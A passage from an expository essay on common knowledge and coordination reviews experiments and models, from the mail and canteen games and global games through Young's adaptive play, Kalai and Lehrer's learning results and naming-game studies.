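| She also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| She also holds second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% |
| She also holds third-order beliefs, or higher | 22% |

In the mail game, Liz needs a third-order belief to see why she should stay at home when her screen shows 2. If people reasoned about that game as Kneeland's subjects did, at most 22 percent would reason that deeply. Extending the argument to a screen that shows 17 requires 30 more orders of belief.

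These percentages may not carry over to other games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) had the same people play a new kind of ring game and several standard games, and warn that the choice of game can affect the measured order enough to invalidate it. A low score is also ambiguous, because a subject may be unable to take another step or, like some players in Strzalecki's model of the mail game, may be able to but doubt that the others can.

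Lederman cites Colin Camerer's 2003 review of laboratory versions of the mail game, along with later work by Kneeland and others, as evidence that many people risk the equivalent of attacking after a finite number of messages. He also cites the butcher-and-baker experiment, in which about half of the players tried to work together without common knowledge. Pinker and his colleagues stress the other half, who held back until they heard the loudspeaker.

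### Coffee before nine

In everyday life, people aren't told which order of knowledge they have. Bolander and colleagues designed a game in which players have to work it out. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. They do best if they meet in the canteen, almost as well if both go to their offices, and very badly if they split up. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office.

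Suppose Liz arrives at 8:40. Robert arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50, so she knows they both have time for coffee. But if he arrives at 8:50, he can't rule out that she will arrive at 9:00. Each ten minutes earlier they arrive adds one order of mutual knowledge that there is time, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. They never miss each other if both always go to the office, but if they go to the canteen at some arrival times and the office at others, they will sometimes be split up, because one will go to the canteen and the other to the office at some pair of neighbouring times.

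Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online and 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark. Nearly everyone who arrived at 8:30 or earlier went to the canteen, as did about 90 percent of those who arrived at 8:40 and about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When one player in a pair arrived at 8:50, the two went to different places almost half the time. Online players started with $10 and could have kept $9.80 over ten rounds by always choosing the office with full confidence. They kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left.

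The players hardly changed their choices as the rounds went by. A player who arrived at 8:40 would not have done better by switching to the office on her own. Her colleague is about equally likely to have come at 8:30, when nearly everyone goes to the canteen, or at 8:50, when half do. She therefore matches him about three times in four if she goes to the canteen, but only about one time in four if she goes to the office. A mismatch costs both players, so choosing the office doesn't protect her. The heavy losses show that the players were stuck in a bad pattern of behaviour, but not that each was responding badly to the others.

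The players' answers afterwards are better evidence of a mistake. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50 when asked what time would be safe for the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4 percent gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 percent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues accept that some players may have meant "common knowledge" in the everyday sense.

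The experimenters also tried an abstract version on 12 other students, with numbered cards in place of arrival times and coloured stones in place of the canteen and the office. They read the rules aloud to the whole class, and players lost all their winnings if they chose different stones. The choices followed much the same curve, so neither a taste for coffee nor doubt about whether the other player had seen the same rules explains the result. In interviews, most students said that some number was low enough to make the better stone completely safe, though a few realised as they talked that this couldn't be right.

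### Public and private signals

If public knowledge has an all-or-nothing effect, people should behave quite differently when they all see the same number than when each sees a slightly different one. The theory of global games also implies that behaviour is harder to predict when the number is public.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 players. Each player chose between a safe payoff, which was 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other, and a risky option that paid Y if enough others chose it too and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and a higher Y required fewer people. In most sessions, ten of the 15 players had to choose the risky option if Y was 40, but only five if it was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each player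 saw a private signal within 10 of it.

Nearly all the players settled on a threshold and took the risk above it. The table compares the average thresholds for success in these sessions with several predictions.

| Value of Y above which players take the risk | Safe payoff of 20 | Safe payoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold in any equilibrium with public information | 20 | 50 |
| Highest threshold in any equilibrium with public information | 76 | 76 |
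| The only equilibrium with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Best reply if each other player tosses a coin | 48 | 56 |
| Observed with public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed with private signals | 44.2 | 54.7 |

After controlling for other differences between sessions, Heinemann and colleagues found that public information lowered the threshold by only about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points. Thresholds varied about as much from session to session with public information as with private signals, so public information didn't make behaviour harder to predict. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also reports only small differences between the two conditions.

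When the safe payoff was 50, players with private signals took the risk at values above about 56, far below the equilibrium threshold of 66. A threshold of 56 is the best choice for a player who takes one step of reasoning and expects the others to choose at random. That rule fits the choices less well when the safe payoff is 20, where the equilibrium is closer to what people did. Heinemann and colleagues could explain the choices in the public sessions by assuming that each player expects every other to take the risk with some fixed probability, which doesn't require thinking about what the others believe.

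These results seem to differ from those of the market game, where the loudspeaker raised the rate of attempts from about 15 to about 85 percent, because the private conditions are different. In the market game, a baker with private knowledge has no idea whether the butcher has heard anything. Heinemann's players lacked common knowledge of Y, but they all knew that everyone else had a signal within 20 of their own. Each could therefore make a good guess at what the others would do, and publicity seems to matter much less when people can do that.

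### Players who take turns

Experiments on the centipede game test a different kind of depth, because backward induction requires the first player to think through every later move. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiment, only about 7 percent of four-move games ended at the first move. One explanation is that people can't reason that far, and another is that they can but don't expect their opponents to.

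Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tried to separate these explanations in 2009 by recruiting chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards. In their field experiment, 69 percent of games between chess players ended at the first move. In the laboratory, students also stopped earlier when they knew their opponents were chess players rather than other students. This suggests that students could follow the argument but needed a reason to think their opponents would follow it too.

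Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found nearly the opposite in 2011. Their chess players almost never stopped at the first move, although many of them reasoned backwards correctly in another game, a race to reach 100 in which one player can force a win. Players' success in the race did not predict what they did in the centipede game. This is strong evidence against the idea that people pass because they can't work out the solution, but it doesn't explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently.

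In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (2015), Yun Wang objects that nobody can verify whether chess players have common knowledge of rationality. Wang instead asked players directly for their beliefs. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh played 15 rounds of a three-move centipede game. Half played the usual version, in which the total payoff grows if players pass, and half played a version in which the total was always 50. First movers predicted whether the second mover would pass. Second movers gave probabilities for each combination of the first mover's plan and prediction, and gave them again if the first mover passed. Players earned money for accurate predictions.

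Most players chose sensibly given their own beliefs. The share who did so was below 100 percent, but not significantly below 80 percent. Their beliefs departed further from the theory, and many second movers were not certain at the start that the first mover was rational. This certainty became more common over the rounds in the version with a fixed total, but not in the usual version.

After seeing the first mover pass, few second movers were certain that she was rational and was hoping they would pass too, which is the explanation Battigalli and Siniscalchi's rule would favour. The test is strict, because it counts a player who is 95 percent sure as not believing. But the result suggests that people don't hold on to the most rational explanation available as firmly as the rule requires.

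Wang suggests that some players also care about the total payoff. Such players would have a reason to pass in the usual version of the game but not in the one with a fixed total, and others couldn't be sure whether they were facing one. If so, players lack common knowledge of one another's payoffs as well as rationality, and the move at which they stop doesn't directly show how many steps of reasoning they take.

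### Is common knowledge a separate state of mind?

Pinker and his colleagues conclude from the market game that people represent common knowledge as a distinct category and take it as grounds for coordinating. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, which Pinker wrote with De Freitas, Thomas and DeScioli in 2019, argues that people are highly sensitive to the difference between common knowledge and shared or private knowledge. In his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, Pinker uses the idea to explain political power, financial bubbles, blushing and why people hint instead of saying what they mean.

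Level-k reasoning offers a rival explanation of the market game. In this explanation, the shallowest players try to work together whenever they know the price is high, and each deeper type makes the best reply to the type just below it.

| Steps of reasoning | Private | Second-order | Third-order | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | tries | tries | tries | tries |
| One | works alone | tries | tries | tries |
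| Two | works alone | works alone | tries | tries |
| Three or more | works alone | works alone | works alone | tries |

This explains why the rate is lowest with private knowledge and highest with common knowledge, without assuming that anyone has a special concept of common knowledge. But it also predicts that more people will try with third-order knowledge than with second-order knowledge, unless nobody takes exactly two steps. Kneeland's subjects had no such gap, since between 22 and 27 percent of them fell at each depth from bare rationality upwards. If the rates with second-order and third-order knowledge are about equal, and the loudspeaker adds another 35 percentage points, a simple level-k model fits poorly and Pinker's account fits better.

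Even so, the loudspeaker might work without making people think about one another's beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, concede this about the earlier experiments. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at full moon, and a public event might likewise directly trigger an urge to coordinate.

They therefore asked people what others would believe. In one story, Edward is watering a shared garden when a car crashes in the street. In one version, his neighbour Sally is there with him; in another, she hears about the crash and about Edward from her roommate. Sixty participants rated how certain they were that Edward had thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six levels of knowledge about knowledge. When the characters had witnessed the event together, average certainty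 fell only from 76 out of 100 at two levels to 73 at six. Certainty was far lower when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

The participants then judged a sentence with 18 levels, too many for anyone to hold in mind. After a public event, 63 percent agreed that Edward would be justified in believing it, compared with 23 percent when the information was one-sided. In a second study, which used cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill, 90 percent agreed after a public event and 18 percent when neither guard could see the other.

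These answers fit the fixed-point definition, under which people grasp common knowledge in one step from a public event, so they are poor evidence that anyone reasons through six levels. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests for people and language models, counting the nested beliefs in a question overstates the depth needed to answer it, because one event that everyone saw can settle every level at once.

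The participants also made the error that Bolander and colleagues describe, crediting the characters with some unjustified higher-order beliefs. The error is easy to make: De Freitas and Pinker themselves credited a character with one level of belief too many, which left a gap in their questions until Huang noticed it.

On the whole, the evidence supports a modest version of Pinker's view. People recognise public events, treat them as a good reason to coordinate, and can tell that such events justify beliefs of any order. The evidence doesn't support the claim that coordination requires common knowledge, which De Freitas and colleagues repeat in 2026. Half of the players in the market game tried to coordinate without it, and pairs in the canteen game who both arrived before 8:50 met more than 86 percent of the time. De Freitas and colleagues also use "common knowledge" loosely enough to include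 common p-belief, which brings their view closer to that of their critics, though Lederman doubts that people usually have even common p-belief.

We can't tell from these experiments whether publicity has its own effect or works only by making people more confident that their partner will act. Experimenters could test this by asking each player how likely the partner is to take part, then comparing players who gave the same estimate, some after a public announcement and others after private messages. If the two groups take the risk equally often, a few levels of reasoning and a good estimate of what the partner will do would be enough to explain people's behavior. If those who heard the announcement still take the risk more often, Pinker's separate category would have much stronger support.

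## Can learning take the place of knowledge?

People can often estimate what a partner will do from experience, without working out what the partner expects of them. Bicchieri relies on this kind of learning to escape her dilemma, and on an evolutionary process to keep the resulting order in place. According to Janssen, the last chapters of Bicchieri's book suggest that norms emerge in small groups and then spread to the rest of society. Janssen regretted that she did not discuss economists' recent work, which turns this idea into models that we can check.

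### Conventions with and without common knowledge

Lewis defined convention in terms of people who repeatedly face the same coordination problem. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. These three conditions must also be common knowledge among them.

The last condition is very demanding in a large society. American drivers keep to the right, expect others to, and want to as long as others do, but most of them will never meet, which makes it hard for these facts to become common knowledge. If new conventions had to meet this condition before they could work, few would get started.

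Other definitions leave the condition out. Sugden (1986) defines a convention, roughly, as any stable equilibrium in a game that has more than one. Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) defines it as an equilibrium that everyone expects in such a game. Neither definition requires people to know anything about each other's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts Hume's example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having agreed to. Each can adjust to the other's stroke by feel.

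The dispute is partly about what "convention" should mean. Lewis wanted to exclude cases where people coordinate only because they have false beliefs about each other. Sugden and Young wanted to explain how a pattern of behaviour arises and lasts, which leaves open how much people have to know.

### Three buttons are easier than two

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies how two players should learn to match when they play repeatedly. Suppose Liz and Robert sit in separate rooms, each with three identical buttons. Each of her buttons is wired to a different one of his, and they win a dollar whenever they press a connected pair. The wiring is random, so it doesn't help for both to press the left button. After each round, each learns which of their own buttons is wired to the one the other pressed.

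In the first round, they can only press at random, which gives them a one in three chance of matching. If they match, they press the same buttons again. If they miss, they have used buttons from two of the three connected pairs, which leaves one pair untouched. Both can identify that pair, so each presses their button from it in the second round, and they are certain to match.

With only two buttons each, a miss leaves no untouched pair. Each player can stay with the same button or switch, and they miss again if both stay or both switch. They have to keep choosing at random until they match. On average they miss once before their first match, compared with two-thirds of a miss with three buttons. One time in four, they still haven't matched after two rounds.

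The players don't need a focal point at the start, because their past choices create one. But Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that the players usually still need a shared convention. Once Liz and Robert have matched with two buttons, they could press the same pair every time or alternate between the two pairs. Either plan would earn them a dollar every round if both followed it, but if Liz repeats her choice while Robert alternates, they miss.

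With three buttons, there is only one best plan. If the players match in the first round, nothing distinguishes the other two pairs of buttons, so pressing the same buttons again is the only way to be sure of another match. Goyal and Janssen report that the best plan is also unique with five options if the players care little enough about later rounds. With two, four, or more than five options, even players who reason as a team may settle on different plans.

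Goyal and Janssen argue that rationality alone gives players no reason to repeat a choice that worked, though in practice nearly everyone would. They cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued that a player has a reason to follow a precedent only if she expects the other player to follow it, and he is in the same position. It may also be unclear what counts as following the precedent. Suppose Liz and Robert met last week at the coffee bar on the second floor, and the bar has since moved to the third. Going back to the same place could now mean going to either floor.

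### Learning from small samples

Young (1993) showed in *The Evolution of Conventions* that a population can learn to coordinate "without any common knowledge and with only a small amount of rationality". In his model, called adaptive play, each round goes as follows.

1. Chance picks two people from a large population to play the game.
2. Each looks at a random sample of recent rounds, such as 10 of the last 30, and counts what people in the partner's position did.
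3. Each assumes that the partner will behave like the people in the sample, and chooses the best reply.
4. Once in a while, a player makes a mistake or experiments, and does something else.
5. The result joins the record, and the oldest round drops out of it.

The players respond to samples of past play without thinking about what their partners believe. Yet if nobody makes mistakes and each sample is a small enough part of the record, the record of a coordination game will eventually contain only the same matching choices. Every sample then leads players to make the same choice again, so the pattern continues. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Wallace and Young, 2015) describes this kind of equilibrium as a resting point of the population, not as a fit between players' beliefs and strategies.

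The samples have to be incomplete, so this is another case in which players do better with less information. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives an example in which two people do best if one yields and the other doesn't, as when they meet at a narrow door. Suppose that in every round on record, both yielded or neither did. If both players study the whole record, they draw the same conclusion and do the same thing again. Bokrantz's payoffs rule out ties, so the players never coordinate. If each sees only part of the record, they will sometimes draw different conclusions, and one will go through while the other waits.

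### Which convention lasts

Occasional mistakes can move a population from one convention to another. Bokrantz uses a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose a share p of the people in a hunter's sample hunted the stag. He expects 4p from hunting the stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from hunting a hare, so the stag is better only if p is above 2/3. In a sample of 10, four hare hunters are enough to make him switch from stag to hare, while it takes seven stag hunters to make him switch from hare to stag. In Hi-Lo the numbers are reversed, so it takes seven people choosing Lo to make someone switch from Hi to Lo, and only four choosing Hi to make someone switch back.

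| Game | Convention | Mistakes in a sample of 10 needed to upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag and get 4 | 4 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt hares and get 2 | 7 |
| Hi-Lo | Both choose Hi and get 2 | 7 |
| Hi-Lo | Both choose Lo and get 1 | 4 |

If players make a mistake once in a thousand choices, the chance that four given choices are all mistakes is one in a trillion. For seven choices it is a billion times smaller. The population therefore leaves the stag convention far more easily than it returns to it. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time hunting hares, even if it started by hunting stag.

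In two-player games like these, adaptive play favours the choice that is best for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either option. This is Hi in Hi-Lo, but in the stag hunt it is hare, which gives each hunter half of what they could have had by hunting stag together. Players in global games with accurate private signals also end up making this choice, but through many rounds of reasoning about each other's rationality.

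In other games, the favoured convention can be the fairer one. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, considers three norms for property in marriage. If either spouse owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1, while joint ownership gives each 3. Joint ownership lasts longest, because after only a few departures from a one-sided norm, the people who do badly under it will try something else.

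These predictions depend on details of the model. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which a player can draw the same past round several times. A single mistake can then make up a player's whole sample, so the population leaves either convention about equally easily, and the stag-hunting convention survives too.

Reaching the long-run outcome can also take a very long time. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) gives the example of shoppers at a farmers' market in Madison, Wisconsin, who all walk counterclockwise although clockwise would work just as well. It models such a choice with a population that remembers only two rounds. If players have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing at random, there is still a 99 percent chance that the original convention is in place after a million rounds. For most purposes, the convention such a population started with matters more than the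 one that would win in the end.

Laboratory groups also settle into patterns that depend on how they start. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) compares theories of learning with experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. In one experiment, people repeatedly played a version of the weak-link game, in which everyone does best if all choose 7. Most pairs who stayed together learned to choose 7, but in groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice soon fell to 1. Learning what to expect of each other led the large groups to the worst equilibrium.

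### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

Young's players treat their partners' behaviour as fixed, although their partners are learning too. Rational players would take this into account, but doing so doesn't always help them. Suppose Liz keeps going to the second floor and Robert to the third, because each expects the other to switch floors next time. They can go on expecting this no matter how many times they fail to meet.

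In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which rational players do learn. Each player starts with probabilities for the other's possible plans (what the other would do after every possible history) and updates them during play. If both players give positive probability to the plan the other is actually following, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. Goyal and Janssen call this condition the "grain of truth" assumption and illustrate it with an example like the following.

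Before each visit to the store, Liz thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Robert will switch to the second floor this time and stay with it for good. She still expects him there no matter how often he has gone to the third floor, so she keeps going to the second. If Robert has the same belief about her and the third floor, he keeps going to the third. Both are rational given what they believe, but they never meet, because each gave zero probability to the other never switching.

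Now suppose Liz gives a 1 percent probability to Robert always going to the third floor, and divides the other 99 percent as before.

| Times Liz has seen Robert go to the third floor | Her probability that he goes there next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 63% |

On the fifth visit, she goes to the third floor and finds him there. Robert had always thought she might switch at this point, so both had a grain of truth in their beliefs, and they meet from then on.

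But if Robert is as open-minded as Liz, they fail. After four misses, he also decides that she will never move, so on the fifth visit she goes to the third floor and he goes to the second. Each concludes that the other has switched for good, and on the sixth visit they swap floors again. Each has now seen the other do something they thought impossible, because neither had considered that the other might also be allowing for a stubborn partner and acting on it.

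John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty is widespread. Suppose each player can learn to predict the other as long as the other's plan comes from some varied set, and the two players' sets are similar. Then in many repeated games, a player who makes the best use of her predictions will choose a plan outside the set that the other can learn to predict. Adding more plans to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best replies change too. Goyal and Janssen point out that there are uncountably many possible plans, but a player can give positive probability to only countably many.

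Dean Foster and Young showed in 2001 that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When one player acts on a prediction, the other sees the action and may change his behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. Their examples are games of conflict, in which each player gains by being unpredictable. Liz and Robert want to be predictable, so this result threatens coordination less than Nachbar's does.

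Even when Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds, the players may not end up on the same floor every time. Goyal and Janssen note that choosing floors at random forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so is alternating between two floors.

### Has the demand for knowledge returned?

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is much weaker than what Aumann and Brandenburger assumed for two players, who each had to be certain of what the other expected. Here it is enough for Liz to give Robert's actual plan a tiny probability, and she doesn't need to know anything about his beliefs. But each player's beliefs must still fit the other's plan, and being rational doesn't guarantee that they will.

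Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need a convention about which patterns to take seriously, such as expecting someone who has gone to the third floor ten times to go there again. They argue that social scientists must assume some conventions already exist to explain how others arise, though they accept that this shared background can be fairly vague. In later work, Kalai and Lehrer found that players can learn to predict the near future if their beliefs give some weight to every neighbourhood of the true plan, even if they give none to the plan itself.

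This argument is strong for players who try to anticipate how their partners are learning, but it has less force against Young's model. His players also need similar habits of learning, since they all take the recent past as a guide and agree on what counts as playing the same game again. But people could get these habits from a similar upbringing, and nobody has to know that the others have them. However, the players can be wrong about their partners while a convention is forming, and the convention they reach may be a poor one.

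### Naming a face

In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether conventions arise in this way among people, using online groups of 24 to 96 players. In each round, the computer paired the players up, showed both partners a picture of the same face, and asked each to type a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each player then saw what their partner had typed. The players didn't know how many people were in the group, or that the experimenters wanted to see whether the whole group would agree.

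The whole group came to use a single name when anyone could meet anyone else, but different parts of the network usually settled on different names when people met only a few fixed neighbours. The players shared some background, since they knew the rules and could assume that their partner wanted to match. But a name could not have become common knowledge in the group before it caught on, because players didn't know how large the group was. The result fits Young's account well and is hard to reconcile with the view that a convention needs common knowledge to get started.

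Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the game in 2025 with groups of language models that remembered only their own recent rounds. The models also converged on shared names, and sometimes a group strongly favoured a name that individual models had shown no preference for.

Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues reported in 2018 that a committed minority could overturn an established name once the minority made up about a quarter of the group. A cluster of mistakes upsets a convention in a similar way in Young's model, but this minority acted on purpose.

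### When nobody answers

In these experiments, players always found out what their partner had chosen. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when people often get no response. The model has 500 agents in a network and several rival items, such as slang terms, that could become common ground. Each agent has a degree of certainty that others know each item. In each step, one agent sends an item to a neighbour, who accepts or rejects it. If the reply gets lost, the sender has to interpret the silence.

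Ye and colleagues modeled in-person conversation by assuming that senders miss one reply in ten and treat silence as rejection. With up to eight items, the whole network usually came to share one common ground. They modeled online conversation by assuming that senders miss half the replies and treat silence as neutral. The network then split into about two groups with two items, and about 12 groups with 16 items. When senders took silence as acceptance, most agents ended up with no common ground if there were many items and many lost replies.

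Clear replies were not enough to unite the network. When there were many items, agents agreed most reliably if replies often got lost and senders took silence as rejection, because they then dropped most of the rival items. Treating silence as a bad sign keeps Liz and Robert at home in the mail game, but it helps these agents settle on one item because they don't need to be sure of each other before they act.

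In the simulation by Ye and colleagues, an agent's certainty concerns only whether others know an item, not what they think she knows, and the researchers count agents as sharing common ground when their certainties are similar. The simulation therefore shows how people's expectations could come to agree through many separate conversations, without anyone reaching the higher orders of knowledge. This is not quite a way for finite minds to solve the puzzle of common knowledge, as the researchers present it.
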